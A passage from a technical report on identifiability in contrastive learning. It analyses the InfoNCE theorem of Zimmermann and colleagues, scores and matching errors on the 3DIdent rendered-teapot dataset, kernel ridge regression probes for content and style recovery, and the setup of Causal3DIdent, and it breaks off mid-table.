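Zimmermann and colleagues built 3DIdent to test a theorem about contrastive learning, and in particular about a family of losses called InfoNCE. Training uses three kinds of image. There is a starting image x, its partner x̃ in a positive pair, and M other images x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻ drawn at random from the whole dataset, called negatives. In the usual version, the encoder's output always has a fixed length, so every code lies on a sphere, and the similarity of two images is the dot product of their codes:

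L = E[ −log ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ) ]

The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction inside the logarithm can be read as the probability of picking the true partner from M + 1 candidates. If there are three negatives and all four candidates are equally similar to x, the probability is 1/4 and the loss is log 4, or 1.39. If the partner's scaled similarity is 2 higher than the others', the probability rises to e²/(e² + 3), or 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34.

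A sphere is a poor match for factors that fill a box, so Zimmermann and colleagues generalised the loss by replacing only the dot product with −δ(f(x), f(x̃)), where δ is a distance between codes. Closer codes count as more similar, and codes no longer need a fixed norm.

### From the loss to a linear map

The theorem for box-shaped factors assumes that the factors are uniformly distributed over the box Z. It also assumes that the partner of a scene z has factors z̃ with probability proportional to exp(−δ(z̃, z)/λ), so nearby scenes are more likely to be partners, and λ controls how far apart partners tend to be. The loss must use the same distance δ. The renderer must be differentiable and never produce the same image for two different scenes, the encoder must be differentiable and flexible enough, and the number of negatives M must be infinite. The proof concerns the map h = f∘g from true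 factors to code.

**The loss becomes a cross-entropy.** As M grows, the average over the negatives settles to an average over all scenes. The scenes are uniform, so this average equals C(z)/|Z|, where |Z| is the volume of the box and

C(z) = ∫ exp(−δ(h(z), h(z′))/τ) dz′

Substituting this into the loss gives, in the limit,

L − log M + log|Z| = E[ δ(h(z̃), h(z))/τ + log C(z) ] = E[ −log q(z̃|z) ]

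with q(z̃|z) = exp(−δ(h(z̃), h(z))/τ) / C(z). The function q is a probability density over partners. In effect, the encoder's code defines a guess about which scenes go together, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that guess and the true distribution of pairs p.

**The minimum preserves distances.** A cross-entropy is lowest when the guess equals the truth, and the encoder can reach that minimum, since h(z) = z, suitably scaled, makes them equal. At the minimum, then, q(z̃|z) = p(z̃|z) for every pair of scenes. Set z̃ equal to z. Both distances are then zero and both exponentials are 1, so the two densities can only agree if their normalising constants agree. Cancel these constants, and the exponents have to agree as well:

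δ(h(z̃), h(z)) = (τ/λ) · δ(z̃, z)

So distances in the code equal distances between the true factors, up to one constant scale. The proof does not use the form of the renderer g, so the theorem can apply even when g is unknown.

**Distance-preserving maps are linear, apart from a shift.** With ordinary straight-line distance, the midpoint between two scenes is the only point that lies half their distance from each of them. Since h preserves distances up to scale, it must send that midpoint to the midpoint of the two codes. The same holds for quarter points, eighth points and so on, so h sends straight lines to straight lines and keeps evenly spaced points evenly spaced. Therefore h(z) = Az + b for some matrix A. The general proof, which covers other distances too, uses a theorem that Mankiewicz published in 1972.

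The proof is even shorter on the sphere. There the true pairs follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a normal distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The same argument shows that h preserves dot products, so z·z̃ = h(z)·h(z̃) up to scale. Differentiating once in z and once in z̃ gives I = J(z)ᵀJ(z̃), where J is the matrix of derivatives of h. This can hold for every pair of points only if J is orthogonal and the same everywhere, so h is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

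### When only reordering and sign flips remain

Linear recovery leaves the factors mixed, as in the rotated codes earlier in the report. Whether the ambiguity shrinks further depends on which linear maps preserve the distance δ. No rotation changes straight-line distance, which corresponds to normally distributed steps between partners, but some rotations change other distances. Suppose δ is the sum of the absolute changes in each factor, as it is when steps follow a Laplace distribution. Changing hue by 1 but not position then gives a distance of 1. Rotating by 45 degrees turns this change into 0.71 in each of two code dimensions, for a distance of 1.41. Because this rotation changes the distance, it cannot minimise the loss.

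Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this works for every L^α distance with α ≥ 1 except α = 2. For these α, the only linear maps that preserve the distance (Σ|zⱼ − z̃ⱼ|^α)^(1/α), up to a common rescaling, are those that reorder the factors and flip their signs. Zheng and colleagues give the same reason in terms of symmetry, since a Laplace distribution, unlike a Gaussian, has preferred directions along the axes.

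Restricting the code to a box can also remove the rotation, even when the steps are normal. If the code must fill a cube just as the factors do, a distance-preserving map from one to the other sends corners to corners, so it can only reorder and reflect the axes. Zimmermann and colleagues first noticed the effect in their synthetic experiments, where normal steps gave an MCC of 99.77% with a box-shaped code and 58.26% with an unbounded one. They suggested that the box's axis-aligned shape was the likely cause.

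### The scores on 3DIdent

For the image experiments, Zimmermann and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with one extra hidden layer and a ten-dimensional output. They trained each encoder for 200,000 steps and report the mean over three random seeds. Their script fits the linear probe on one part of the evaluation images, scores it on the rest, and computes MCC with Pearson's coefficient. The table gives test scores in percent.

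| How partners arise | Code space | Similarity in the loss | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal steps in the factors | box | squared distance | 96.73 | 98.31 |
| normal steps in the factors | unbounded | squared distance | 96.43 | 54.94 |
| Laplace steps in the factors | box | squared distance | 96.87 | 98.38 |
| normal steps in the factors | sphere | dot product | 65.74 | 42.44 |
| image augmentations | sphere | dot product | 45.51 | 46.34 |
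| none (supervised training) | unbounded | none | 98.67 | 99.33 |

No single code dimension can correlate with a factor more strongly than the best linear combination of all of them, so MCC can hardly exceed the square root of R². With normal steps and a box, the square root of 0.9673 is 98.35% and the MCC is 98.31%, so almost everything a linear probe can recover about a factor is in one dimension. The supervised encoder's MCC matches the square root of its R² to the second decimal.

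With an unbounded code, the ceiling is 98.2% but the MCC is only 54.94%, again because of the rotation. By a rough calculation, a random rotation of ten independent factors gives an MCC a little above 50%, so the encoder separates the factors only about as well as chance.

Drawing the steps from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, while keeping squared distance in the loss, breaks the assumption that the loss matches the distribution of the pairs, but the scores barely change. The same mismatch also had little effect on the synthetic data, where the MCC with a box-shaped code was 99.76%.

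The scores drop sharply when the codes lie on a sphere. Ten coordinates with a fixed length have only nine free directions, so any continuous encoder must give some different scenes the same code. Losing one direction in ten would not by itself account for the loss of a third of the variance. The sphere is also curved, and the negatives push the codes apart until they spread over all of it, so a linear probe probably misses some of the information still in the code.

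For image augmentations, Zimmermann and colleagues made each image's partner by editing its pixels, as in SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. They cropped a random 8% to 100% of the image, resized the crop to full size, randomly changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes converted the image to greyscale. Cropping shifts the teapot within the frame and the colour changes alter all three hues, so training on these pairs pushes the encoder to ignore factors included in the score.

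The two scores for augmentations are nearly equal, and quite different representations could produce them. An encoder that kept four or five factors perfectly, each in its own dimension, and lost the others would score about 45% on both. An encoder that kept a little of every factor and mixed them might score the same. The paper reports only averages over the ten factors, which cannot distinguish these cases.

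The contrastive encoders with a box score only about one point higher on the training images than on the test images (with normal steps, R² is 97.83% against 96.73%), so little of their shortfall comes from memorising. The supervised encoder's score drops slightly more between training and test.

### How much robustness the table supports

Zimmermann and colleagues write in the abstract that their findings hold "even if these assumptions are severely violated". Their synthetic experiments support this for R². They tried eleven mismatched settings with ten factors, changing the distribution of the factors, the shape of the steps and the assumptions of the loss, and R² never fell below 98%. However, the code space could hold the factors in all eleven settings. None forced a box of factors onto a sphere, the violation that hurt the results on 3DIdent.

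They also found that, in the synthetic data, R² drops sharply when the factors vary less across scenes than between a scene and its partner. A random image is then as close to the starting image as the partner is, so the loss cannot separate the two.

The two lowest rows of the 3DIdent table are the closest to common practice. Most contrastive methods for photographs normalise their codes to a sphere, and they make partners by augmentation because nobody can re-render a photograph with slightly different factors. In the table, this combination recovers less than half of the variance. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge both drops, attributing the first to an encoder that is too restricted to model the true pairs, and the second to a greater mismatch between the pairs that the loss assumes and those that augmentation produces. They also conclude that contrastive learning succeeds in practice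 because it approximately inverts the process that generated the images, but most of the evidence for this comes from the settings least like common practice.

There are reasons not to count these rows too heavily against them. Practical encoders usually have far more than ten outputs, so a sphere would not lose information as it does here. Researchers also choose augmentations to make an encoder ignore properties such as framing and tint, which helps it recognise objects but lowers its score on a test where position and hue make up six of the ten factors. The table has no run that combines augmentations with a box-shaped code or a larger sphere, so it cannot separate the loss caused by the pairs from the loss caused by the geometry.

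The evidence suggests that if paired images differ by small, distance-based steps in the true factors, and the representation space can hold those factors, the exact distribution of the steps hardly matters for linear recovery. An experimenter with a renderer can arrange both conditions.

### A quarter of a million images in ten dimensions

The steps between paired scenes in 3DIdent are approximate, because the theorem lets a partner have any factors in the box but Zimmermann and colleagues rendered a fixed set of images. To make a pair, they take a stored scene z and draw a target z̃′ from the normal or Laplace distribution around it. The target has no image, so they use the image of the stored scene whose factors are closest to the target's, a method called nearest-neighbour matching.

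The match is closer when the scenes fill the box more densely, but 250,000 scenes are sparse in ten dimensions. A regular grid of that many scenes would have about 3.5 values per axis (250,000^(1/10)), fewer than any factor has in 3D Shapes.

The typical gap follows from the volume of a ten-dimensional ball of radius r, which is (π⁵/120)·r¹⁰, or about 2.55·r¹⁰. In the unit cube, a ball around the target contains one stored scene on average when 250,000 × 2.55 × r¹⁰ = 1, which gives r ≈ 0.26. The true distance is a little larger because the walls of the cube cut off part of the ball for many targets.

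A matching error of 0.26, spread evenly over ten factors, is about 0.08 per factor, or 8% of each factor's range. That is about 15 degrees around each axis for the teapot's rotation and about half a unit out of six for its position. The default step size in the released script is 0.1. If this is a share of each factor's range, the intended change in an angle is about 18 degrees, and the matching error is almost as large.

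This does limited harm to normal steps. The two errors add up roughly as independent variations do, so the typical difference between partners grows from 0.10 to about 0.13 per factor but stays bell-shaped, which still approximately satisfies the theorem. Laplace steps are distorted more, because they change most factors very little and a few a lot, and a miss of 0.08 in every factor hides the small changes. The Laplace and normal pairs in 3DIdent are therefore more alike than the distributions they are meant to follow, so it is unsurprising that swapping one for the other had almost no effect. The synthetic experiments give better evidence of robustness to this mismatch, because there the program can compute an observation for any factor values.

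The starting scene is itself one of the stored scenes, so the search could also return it. With steps of 0.1, the target lies about 0.3 from the starting scene, not much further than from the nearest other stored scene. By the same volume calculation, the starting scene would be the closest match in nearly a quarter of cases, giving a pair of identical images. Zimmermann and colleagues do not say whether their search excludes the starting scene. Identical pairs would not mislead the encoder, but it would learn nothing from them about how factors change.

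Halving the gap by rendering more images takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many scenes, about 256 million. At the speed of the original run, a single graphics card would need around 17 years. Rendering the partners directly takes far less computation, since it adds only one image per pair. Bizeul and colleagues did this in 3DIdentBox, where they drew the factors of both images in a pair from a chosen distribution and rendered each image separately.

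### Four losses on the same images

The theorem above assumes that the factors are uniformly distributed, which real factors rarely are. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023) removed this assumption in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* and extended the result from InfoNCE to three other contrastive losses: the spectral contrastive loss, the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ) objective, and noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), in which the encoder learns to classify a pair as real or random.

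All four losses push the encoder towards the same quantity, which is how much likelier two images are as a real pair than as two separate draws. Suppose the partner's density is Q(z̃)·exp(−d(z, z̃))/Z(z), where Q is any function that makes some scenes likelier partners than others and Z(z) normalises the density. The negative logarithm of the ratio is then

d(z, z̃) + log Z(z) + log p(z̃) − log Q(z̃)

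Only the first term depends on both scenes. Matthes and colleagues therefore add two small networks to the loss, one that takes only the first code and one that takes only the second. These can absorb the remaining terms, so the distance between codes has to match d. Ordinary InfoNCE has no such network for the second code and implicitly assumes that Q equals p, which holds for uniform factors with no preferred partners.

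On 3DIdent they followed the earlier protocol, including the nearest-neighbour matching, and used squared distance throughout. The table shows their scores for normal steps, in percent and averaged over two seeds, beside the scores Zimmermann and colleagues reported.

| Loss | R², unbounded | R², box | MCC, unbounded | MCC, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, as in the 2021 paper | 96.43 | 96.73 | 54.94 | 98.31 |
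| InfoNCE with an added network | 97.87 | 98.08 | 56.09 | 98.98 |
| NCE | 98.05 | 97.91 | 55.34 | 98.95 |
| NWJ | 94.03 | 97.67 | 53.82 | 98.79 |
| spectral | 71.07 | 74.92 | 49.88 | 76.02 |

InfoNCE with the added network scores one or two points higher than the 2021 version, even though 3DIdent's factors are uniform and in theory the network has nothing to correct. The matching may be part of the reason. A stored scene in a sparse region is the nearest neighbour of more targets, so it becomes a partner more often, and the network can adjust for that. Small differences in training could also explain the gain, since the earlier scores come from separate runs. On synthetic data, replacing both networks with a single learned constant made little difference.

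The spectral loss did much worse, and Matthes and colleagues also found it less stable on synthetic data. They give a numerical explanation that could account for part of this. In a unit cube with n factors and step size σ, the largest distance in the loss is n/σ^β, where β is 2 for normal steps and 1 for Laplace steps. For ten factors and σ = 0.1 with normal steps, this is 1,000, and a computer rounds the exponential of −1,000 to zero. Very close pairs can therefore hurt training, just as very distant ones do. All four losses also became less accurate on synthetic data as the number of factors grew.

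In both papers, every MCC above 90% that contrastive training reached on 3DIdent comes from an encoder with a box-shaped code. Laplace steps should make the box unnecessary, but only if the loss measures distance by adding up absolute changes. Matthes and colleagues used squared distance even with Laplace steps, and without the box they got MCCs between 52% and 56%. Zimmermann and colleagues reached 98.57% without a box by using the matching loss on synthetic data, but they report no such run on 3DIdent. So on the rendered images, contrastive training has separated the factors only when the encoder was built on the assumption that they fill a box. That assumption holds for 3DIdent by construction, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for photographs.

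### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use 3DIdent to test new theorems, usually with pairs of their own design. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) uses it to test canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for functions of two views whose outputs correlate as strongly as possible. The experiment draws two related sets of factors, finds the nearest stored scene for each, and converts one image to greyscale so that the views resemble images from two different instruments. The score is linear R², which matches the theorem's guarantee of recovery up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift).

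Greyscale makes the three hues hard to recover. Some hue information survives the conversion because some hues look brighter than others, but a method that keeps only what both views share gains little from encoding the hues well. The paper also lists eleven factors in 3DIdent, while the dataset's description lists ten. The extra one may come from the eleven coordinates in the released script's default setting. If so, an R² averaged over eleven coordinates is not directly comparable with the scores above.

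*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) makes partners differently, giving each factor a 20% chance of taking a new random value, so on average two of the ten change. These sparse changes help distinguish the factors, because a rotated code would change in many dimensions when only one factor changed. After training, the evaluation fits linear regressions for the factors and computes DCI disentanglement.

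The matching step also makes these pairs less exact. The experiment replaces both scenes with their nearest stored neighbours, and each replacement moves every factor by about 8% of its range. Factors that should be identical in the two images therefore differ by about 12% of their range, while a factor with a fresh value changes by a third of its range on average. The two kinds of change can still be told apart in most pairs, but unchanged factors no longer match exactly, except in the roughly 11% of pairs where no factor changes. In those pairs, both scenes have the same nearest neighbour, so the encoder receives the same image twice.

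## Scoring with a nonlinear probe: kernel ridge regression

Linear R² suits a theorem that guarantees recovery up to a linear map, but some theorems guarantee less. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study positive pairs in which some factors are always the same in both images. They call these factors content and the factors that may differ style. Training pulls the two codes of a pair together, which penalizes encoding style, and spreads the codes out as much as possible, which rewards encoding all the content. They prove that at the optimum the code equals h(c), where c is the content and h is some invertible function. The theorem does not specify the form of h, and it allows content factors to depend on one another and style to depend on content.

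MCC and MIG are poor tests of this guarantee. Both measure whether a single code dimension captures each factor, but h may mix the content factors in any invertible way, so a code that fully satisfies the theorem can score badly on both. Linear R² can also be low because h may be nonlinear, as in the earlier example of the code (z₁, z₂ + z₁²). Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore fit a flexible function from the code back to each factor and report its R² on held-out data.

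### From similarity to prediction

Their probe is kernel ridge regression. It predicts a factor for a new image from images whose factors are known, and images with similar codes count for more. The Gaussian kernel measures the similarity of two codes:

k(c, c′) = exp(−γ‖c − c′‖²)

Identical codes have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between codes grows. A large γ makes it fall quickly, so the kernel is narrow.

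Suppose the training codes are c₁, …, cₙ and the known values of one factor are y₁, …, yₙ. The method looks for the function f that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(cᵢ))² + α‖f‖²

The left-hand term is the usual squared error. The penalty α‖f‖² is large for functions that bend sharply. The candidate functions come from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a function space built from the kernel. Its defining property is that the value of f at a point c is the inner product of f with the kernel centred on c, or f(c) = ⟨f, k(c, ·)⟩. *RKHS-Based Inference for Nonlinear Granger Causality via Conditional Centering* (2026) states this property in a similar regression on time series.

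This reduces an infinite search to n numbers. Any f splits into a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training codes and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the property above, the remainder is zero at every training code, so it cannot improve the fit, but it does increase the penalty. The best f therefore has no remainder:

f(c) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(cᵢ, c)

Let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between training codes. The predictions at the training codes are then Ka, and ‖f‖² = aᵀKa, so the quantity to minimise is ‖y − Ka‖² + α aᵀKa. Setting the gradient to zero gives

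a = (K + αI)⁻¹ y

This is the exact solution for a given α and γ, so fitting requires no iterative training or random seed. To predict the factor for a new image, the probe computes the similarity between the image's code and every training code, multiplies each similarity by that training code's weight aᵢ, and adds up the results.

With a single training point of value 1, the prediction at that point is 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.9999 for α = 0.0001. With many points, the penalty shrinks a pattern less when many of them share it. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern across the training points, and the fit keeps a share λ/(λ + α) of it, where λ is its eigenvalue. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues. For one normally distributed code dimension, 20,480 points and a wide kernel (γ = 0.01), the eigenvalue is about 390 for a roughly straight line, 7 for a parabola and 0.14 for a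 cubic. With α = 1, the probe keeps almost all of the line, 88% of the parabola and an eighth of the cubic. With α = 0.0001, it keeps nearly all of each. The penalty and the kernel width together determine how curved a function the probe can fit.

The Gaussian kernel is also universal, meaning that weighted sums of such kernels can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, unlike polynomials of a fixed degree. This makes the probe suitable for an unknown h, but universality is a property of the whole family of functions, and how closely one fitted probe approximates h depends on the amount of data.

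### The protocol and its cost

In the appendix, von Kügelgen and colleagues sample 40,960 points and fit the probe on half of them. They standardise every code dimension and factor to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no dimension dominates the distances just because of its units. They use three-fold cross-validation to choose α from 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0001, and γ from 0.01, 0.22, 4.64 and 100. Each setting is fitted on two thirds of the fitting points and scored on the remaining third, repeating until each third has been used for scoring. The 16 settings take 48 fits, plus a final fit of the best setting on all the fitting points.

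The paper calls γ the "kernel variance", but in the formula above γ multiplies the squared distance. If γ were a variance, the four values would correspond to multipliers from 50 down to 0.005, nearly the same range in reverse order, so the difference hardly matters for a grid this broad.

The matrix K has 20,480 × 20,480 entries and takes about 3.4 GB of memory at eight bytes per entry. Solving for the weights takes roughly 3 trillion arithmetic operations, since the work grows with the cube of n. The 48 smaller fits in the search together take about fourteen times as much computation as the final one. With all 250,000 training images of 3DIdent, the matrix would take 500 GB.

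The grid needs to be broad because the best width depends on how many dimensions the code actually uses. The encoders that von Kügelgen and colleagues train on rendered images produce eight-dimensional codes. If the eight dimensions are standardised, the squared distance between two random codes averages 16. If the codes are also normally distributed and independent across dimensions, even a code in the densest region has its nearest neighbour about 0.6 away. The table gives each kernel's value at those two distances.

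| γ | Similarity of a typical pair | Similarity to the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 4.64 | 6 × 10⁻³³ | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

With the widest kernel, all codes count as similar, and the probe fits a straight or gently curved function unless the penalty is tiny. With the narrowest, each code is similar only to itself, so K is nearly the identity matrix. The probe then reproduces its training values almost perfectly and predicts the average everywhere else, so R² is near 1 on the fitting data and near 0 on new data. This setting therefore scores poorly in cross-validation. But if the eight dimensions all follow a single factor, the 20,480 codes lie densely along a curve, and the narrowest kernel becomes useful.

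Other approaches need less computation or memory. *Kernel Ridge Regression with Predicted Feature Inputs* (2025), which regresses on factors estimated from data, searches only over the penalty and sets the kernel width to the median distance between points. For eight standardised dimensions, this would give a γ of about 0.07, between the two widest kernels in the grid. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) probes the low-dimensional code of a simulated pendulum by passing it through 512 fixed random features and training only a linear readout. For 20,480 points, those features would take up 84 MB. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) replaces the kernel with a small neural network and scores it on held-out data. This avoids the large kernel matrix, but the score also depends on how well the network was trained.

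### Three codes for one factor

The difference between the probes is easiest to see with a single factor z, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The table gives each probe's R² with plenty of data.

| Code | Linear probe | Kernel probe |
|---|---|---|
| z³ | 0.84 | about 1 |
| z² | 0 | 0 |
| (sin πz, cos πz), a full turn | 0.61 | close to 1 |
| (sin πz/2, cos πz/2), a half turn | 0.99 | about 1 |

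For one code dimension, linear R² is the squared correlation. The covariance of z and z³ is 1/5, and their variances are 1/3 and 1/7, so R² = (1/25)/(1/21) = 0.84. The kernel probe can learn the cube root, which undoes the distortion. Its fit is slightly too smooth near zero, where the cube root has infinite slope, but this lowers R² by less than 0.01.

The code z² does not preserve the sign of z. A code of 0.25 could come from 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 0, which is also the mean, and no probe can do better. The score of 0 correctly shows that the code is not an invertible function of the factor, but the code still contains information about z, since the same kernel probe would score about 1 if its target were |z|. If z ran only from 0 to 1, squaring it would be invertible, and the linear probe would score 0.94 and the kernel probe about 1.

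The pair (sin, cos) is a natural code for an angle because it changes smoothly all the way round a circle. When z covers a full turn, the cosine is the same for z and −z, so it does not help a linear probe. The sine falls, rises and falls again over the range, so a straight line fits it poorly and the linear R² is only 6/π², or 0.61. MCC does no better, because it matches one code dimension to each factor and the sine's correlation with z is 0.78. The kernel probe can use both coordinates and recover the angle everywhere except at the join between 1 and −1, where it has the same problem as at the two ends of a full colour circle. A smooth probe predicts something near 0 there, and doing so for the 1% of scenes nearest the join would alone lower R² by 0.03. With half a turn, the range of the rotation angles in 3DIdent, there is no join, and the sine is so nearly straight that even the linear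 probe scores 0.99.

### Ten plain numbers instead of an image

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their theorem on vectors before they turned to images. Each scene is ten numbers, five of content and five of style, and the renderer is a small random neural network built to be invertible. To make a positive pair, they kept the content and changed each style number with a fixed probability, drawing its new value from a normal distribution centered on the old one. They trained a seven-layer encoder with five outputs for 300,000 steps. The table gives R² on content and style, averaged over three seeds, for the kernel probe and a linear probe.

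| Chance of each style number changing | Dependence among the factors | Content, kernel | Style, kernel | Content, linear | Style, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 75% | none | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 75% | within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 75% | the same, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

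The content score hardly changes. The style score rises from 0.07 to 0.80 in two steps with different causes, so not all of the rise necessarily reflects a failure to discard style.

The rise to 0.37 does reflect style in the code, because style is still independent of content in that run and a code made only of content could not predict it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that when the content numbers depend on one another, they take up fewer effective dimensions. An encoder with three outputs already captured nearly all of the content, so an encoder with five had spare capacity, which it used for style because that spreads the codes out further. The theorem rules this out at the exact optimum, so the leak is a mild departure from the theory, and a smaller code would reduce it.

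The rise to 0.80 does not require a leak. In this run, each style number is a weighted sum of the five content numbers plus noise. The weights have variance 1, and the content numbers and the noise each have a variance of about 5, so on average content contributes 5 × 5 = 25 to the variance of a style number and the noise contributes 5. An ideal probe given only the true content would therefore score roughly 25/30, or 0.83, on style. The measured score is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds. We can't tell from this score whether the encoder leaks style, because a flawless encoder would produce it and one that leaks some style might too.

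Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, derive the effect for two factors. If Z₂ = aZ₁ + e, where the noise e is independent of Z₁, and the code contains only Z₁, then

R²(Z₂) = R²(Z₁) · a²Var(Z₁) / (a²Var(Z₁) + Var(e))

With a = 1, a variance of 1 for Z₁ and 0.25 for the noise, a perfect code for Z₁ scores 0.8 on a factor it does not contain. In the simulation, a well-trained encoder of Z₁ scored 0.998 on Z₁ and also 0.75 and 0.80 on the other two factors. Mixing those two factors into the code lowered their scores to 0.54 and 0.66. Treating a low style score as the sign of a clean code would therefore have favored the corrupted one.

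This complicates two common ways of interpreting R². *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, treats an R² of 1 on a block of factors as perfect recovery of that block. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) expects a successful encoder to score near 1 on content and significantly lower on style. The definition of von Kügelgen and colleagues requires the code to contain "all and only information about" the content. A high content score is evidence that the code contains all of this information, but not that it contains nothing else. A low style score is evidence for the second condition, but requiring one is fair only when style is nearly independent of content.

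When the factors are known, a simple control is to fit the same probe from the true content to the style and use its score as a reference. A code that scores well above this reference contains some style. Yao and colleagues go further and test, for each factor, whether the code still depends on it when the other factors are held fixed. Their measure, T-MEX, counts the disagreements between the test results and the theory. It averaged 0.12 for the good encoder and 2.00 for the corrupted one.

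### Present, but in what form?

In the vector simulation the "renderer" is invertible, so the raw observations contain all ten numbers. Because the kernel probe is universal, it would score close to 1 on both content and style without an encoder, given enough data. The content score of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that training achieved anything. The style score near 0 in the runs without dependence is better evidence, because the encoder had to remove style from observations that contained it.

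The kernel score shows whether information is present in the code, but not how it is arranged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues distinguish "what" a representation encodes from "how", and their theorem covers only the "what". A linear probe partly shows the "how". In the vector simulation, the linear content scores are within 0.01 of the kernel scores, so the encoder had learned a nearly linear h, although the theorem permits any invertible one.

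Eastwood and colleagues turn the comparison into a measure. They fit probes of increasing capacity to the same code, plot test error against capacity, and compute the area between this curve and the lowest error reached. A small area means that even the weakest probe did almost as well as the best one. They call the resulting score explicitness, and its best value is 1. For their autoencoders on MPI3D, a robotic-arm dataset with seven factors, going from 10 to 100 code dimensions raised explicitness from 0.72 to 0.90 but informativeness only from 0.99 to 1.00. The larger codes contained little new information, but simple probes could use them far more easily.

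Arrangement also determines how much data a later user of the code needs. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) builds several representations of the same two-class problem, with class boundaries that differ in complexity for a learner that relies on nearby examples. The learning curves differ, but they fall onto a single curve once the sample size is divided by a constant that measures this complexity. A narrow Gaussian kernel also relies on nearby examples, so codes that score similarly with 20,480 points can score very differently with 500.

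The probe also predicts only the factors from the code, so it does not measure how much of the code the factors account for. Nearly all the dimensions of a thousand-dimensional code could encode something else. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear probe could already recover two factors almost perfectly from an untrained random network about 100 units wide, but predicting the network's features from the factors gave an R² of only about 0.2 at large widths.

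### Strong probes and small samples

The more flexible the probe, the harder it is to tell whether a good score is due to the code or to the probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, object to universal probes for this reason. They prove that if a family of probes has a finite number of adjustable weights and does not change when the code is rotated, stretched or shifted, it must consist of the polynomials up to some fixed degree. A linear probe has degree 1. With eight code dimensions, a polynomial of degree 2 has 45 coefficients and one of degree 3 has 165, while the kernel probe has a weight for each of its 20,480 training points.

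Polynomials are a sensible choice for Lee and Kondor's question, which is what a simple decoder could extract from a representation. They are less suited to testing a guarantee that a factor is recovered up to any invertible function. If the representation encodes z as z³, recovering z takes a cube root, which no polynomial equals. A polynomial of degree 3 therefore reaches an R² of only about 0.92, which would look like a loss of information even though z³ determines z.

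*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* shows how far probes can disagree. This 2026 study took features from networks that model atoms and molecules, and removed everything that a linear regression could predict from chemical composition. It then probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Ridge regression scored about 0, as intended, but boosted decision trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95. The paper calls this inflation and recommends linear probes for such features. The trees scored high because the linear removal had left nonlinear traces of composition, which they could combine. Their score is misleading as a measure of whether a linear probe can still recover the mass, but it correctly shows that the information remains in the features.

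A strong probe can also mislead when data are scarce, usually by giving a score that is too low. With few points, the search ends up with a wide kernel or a heavy penalty, and either one flattens a strongly curved h. Joshi and colleagues find that R² stays near 0 for codes of pure noise even in small samples, but needs about 500 samples or more to be reliable when the encoder distorts the factors nonlinearly. A low nonlinear score from a few hundred images could therefore reflect either a poor representation or too little data, and refitting with more images is the obvious check.

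Recent work controls for probe capacity in several ways. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, trains probes of increasing width on true and shuffled labels. If the wider probes improve on both, the gain comes from their capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing results with those of probes trained on random representations, and describes a method by Voita and Titov that rewards probes for being both accurate and simple. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) increases capacity to check whether a weak probe explains poor results. Its linear probe did worse on the most intense cases in its data. A two-layer network and a small transformer still had much larger errors on those cases, which points to the representation as the source of the problem.

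## Causal3DIdent: what image augmentations keep and discard

Von Kügelgen and colleagues next asked whether content and style separate in images as well as in vectors, and what common augmentations do to each factor. 3DIdent was not enough for this because its ten factors are independent, although the content theorem allows dependence. Its only object is also a teapot, so it could not be used to check whether a representation keeps the type of object, the information most users want. The group therefore extended the dataset and published the result as *Causal3DIdent* (2021).

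### Seven objects and a causal graph

Causal3DIdent adds a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head to the teapot, which makes object class an eleventh factor. It also adds a causal graph specifying which factors influence others. Class, spotlight position, spotlight hue and background hue are independent, and the last three are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The object's position, rotation and hue each follow a normal distribution centred on a value that depends on other factors, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and truncated to between −1 and 1. In the table, p is the spotlight's position as an angle from −π/2 to π/2, b is the background hue and l is the spotlight hue.

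| Class | Centres of the three rotation angles | Centres of x and y position | Centre of object hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| teapot | −0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| hare | 0.35, −0.35, 0.35 | −sin p, −cos p | (b + l)/2 |
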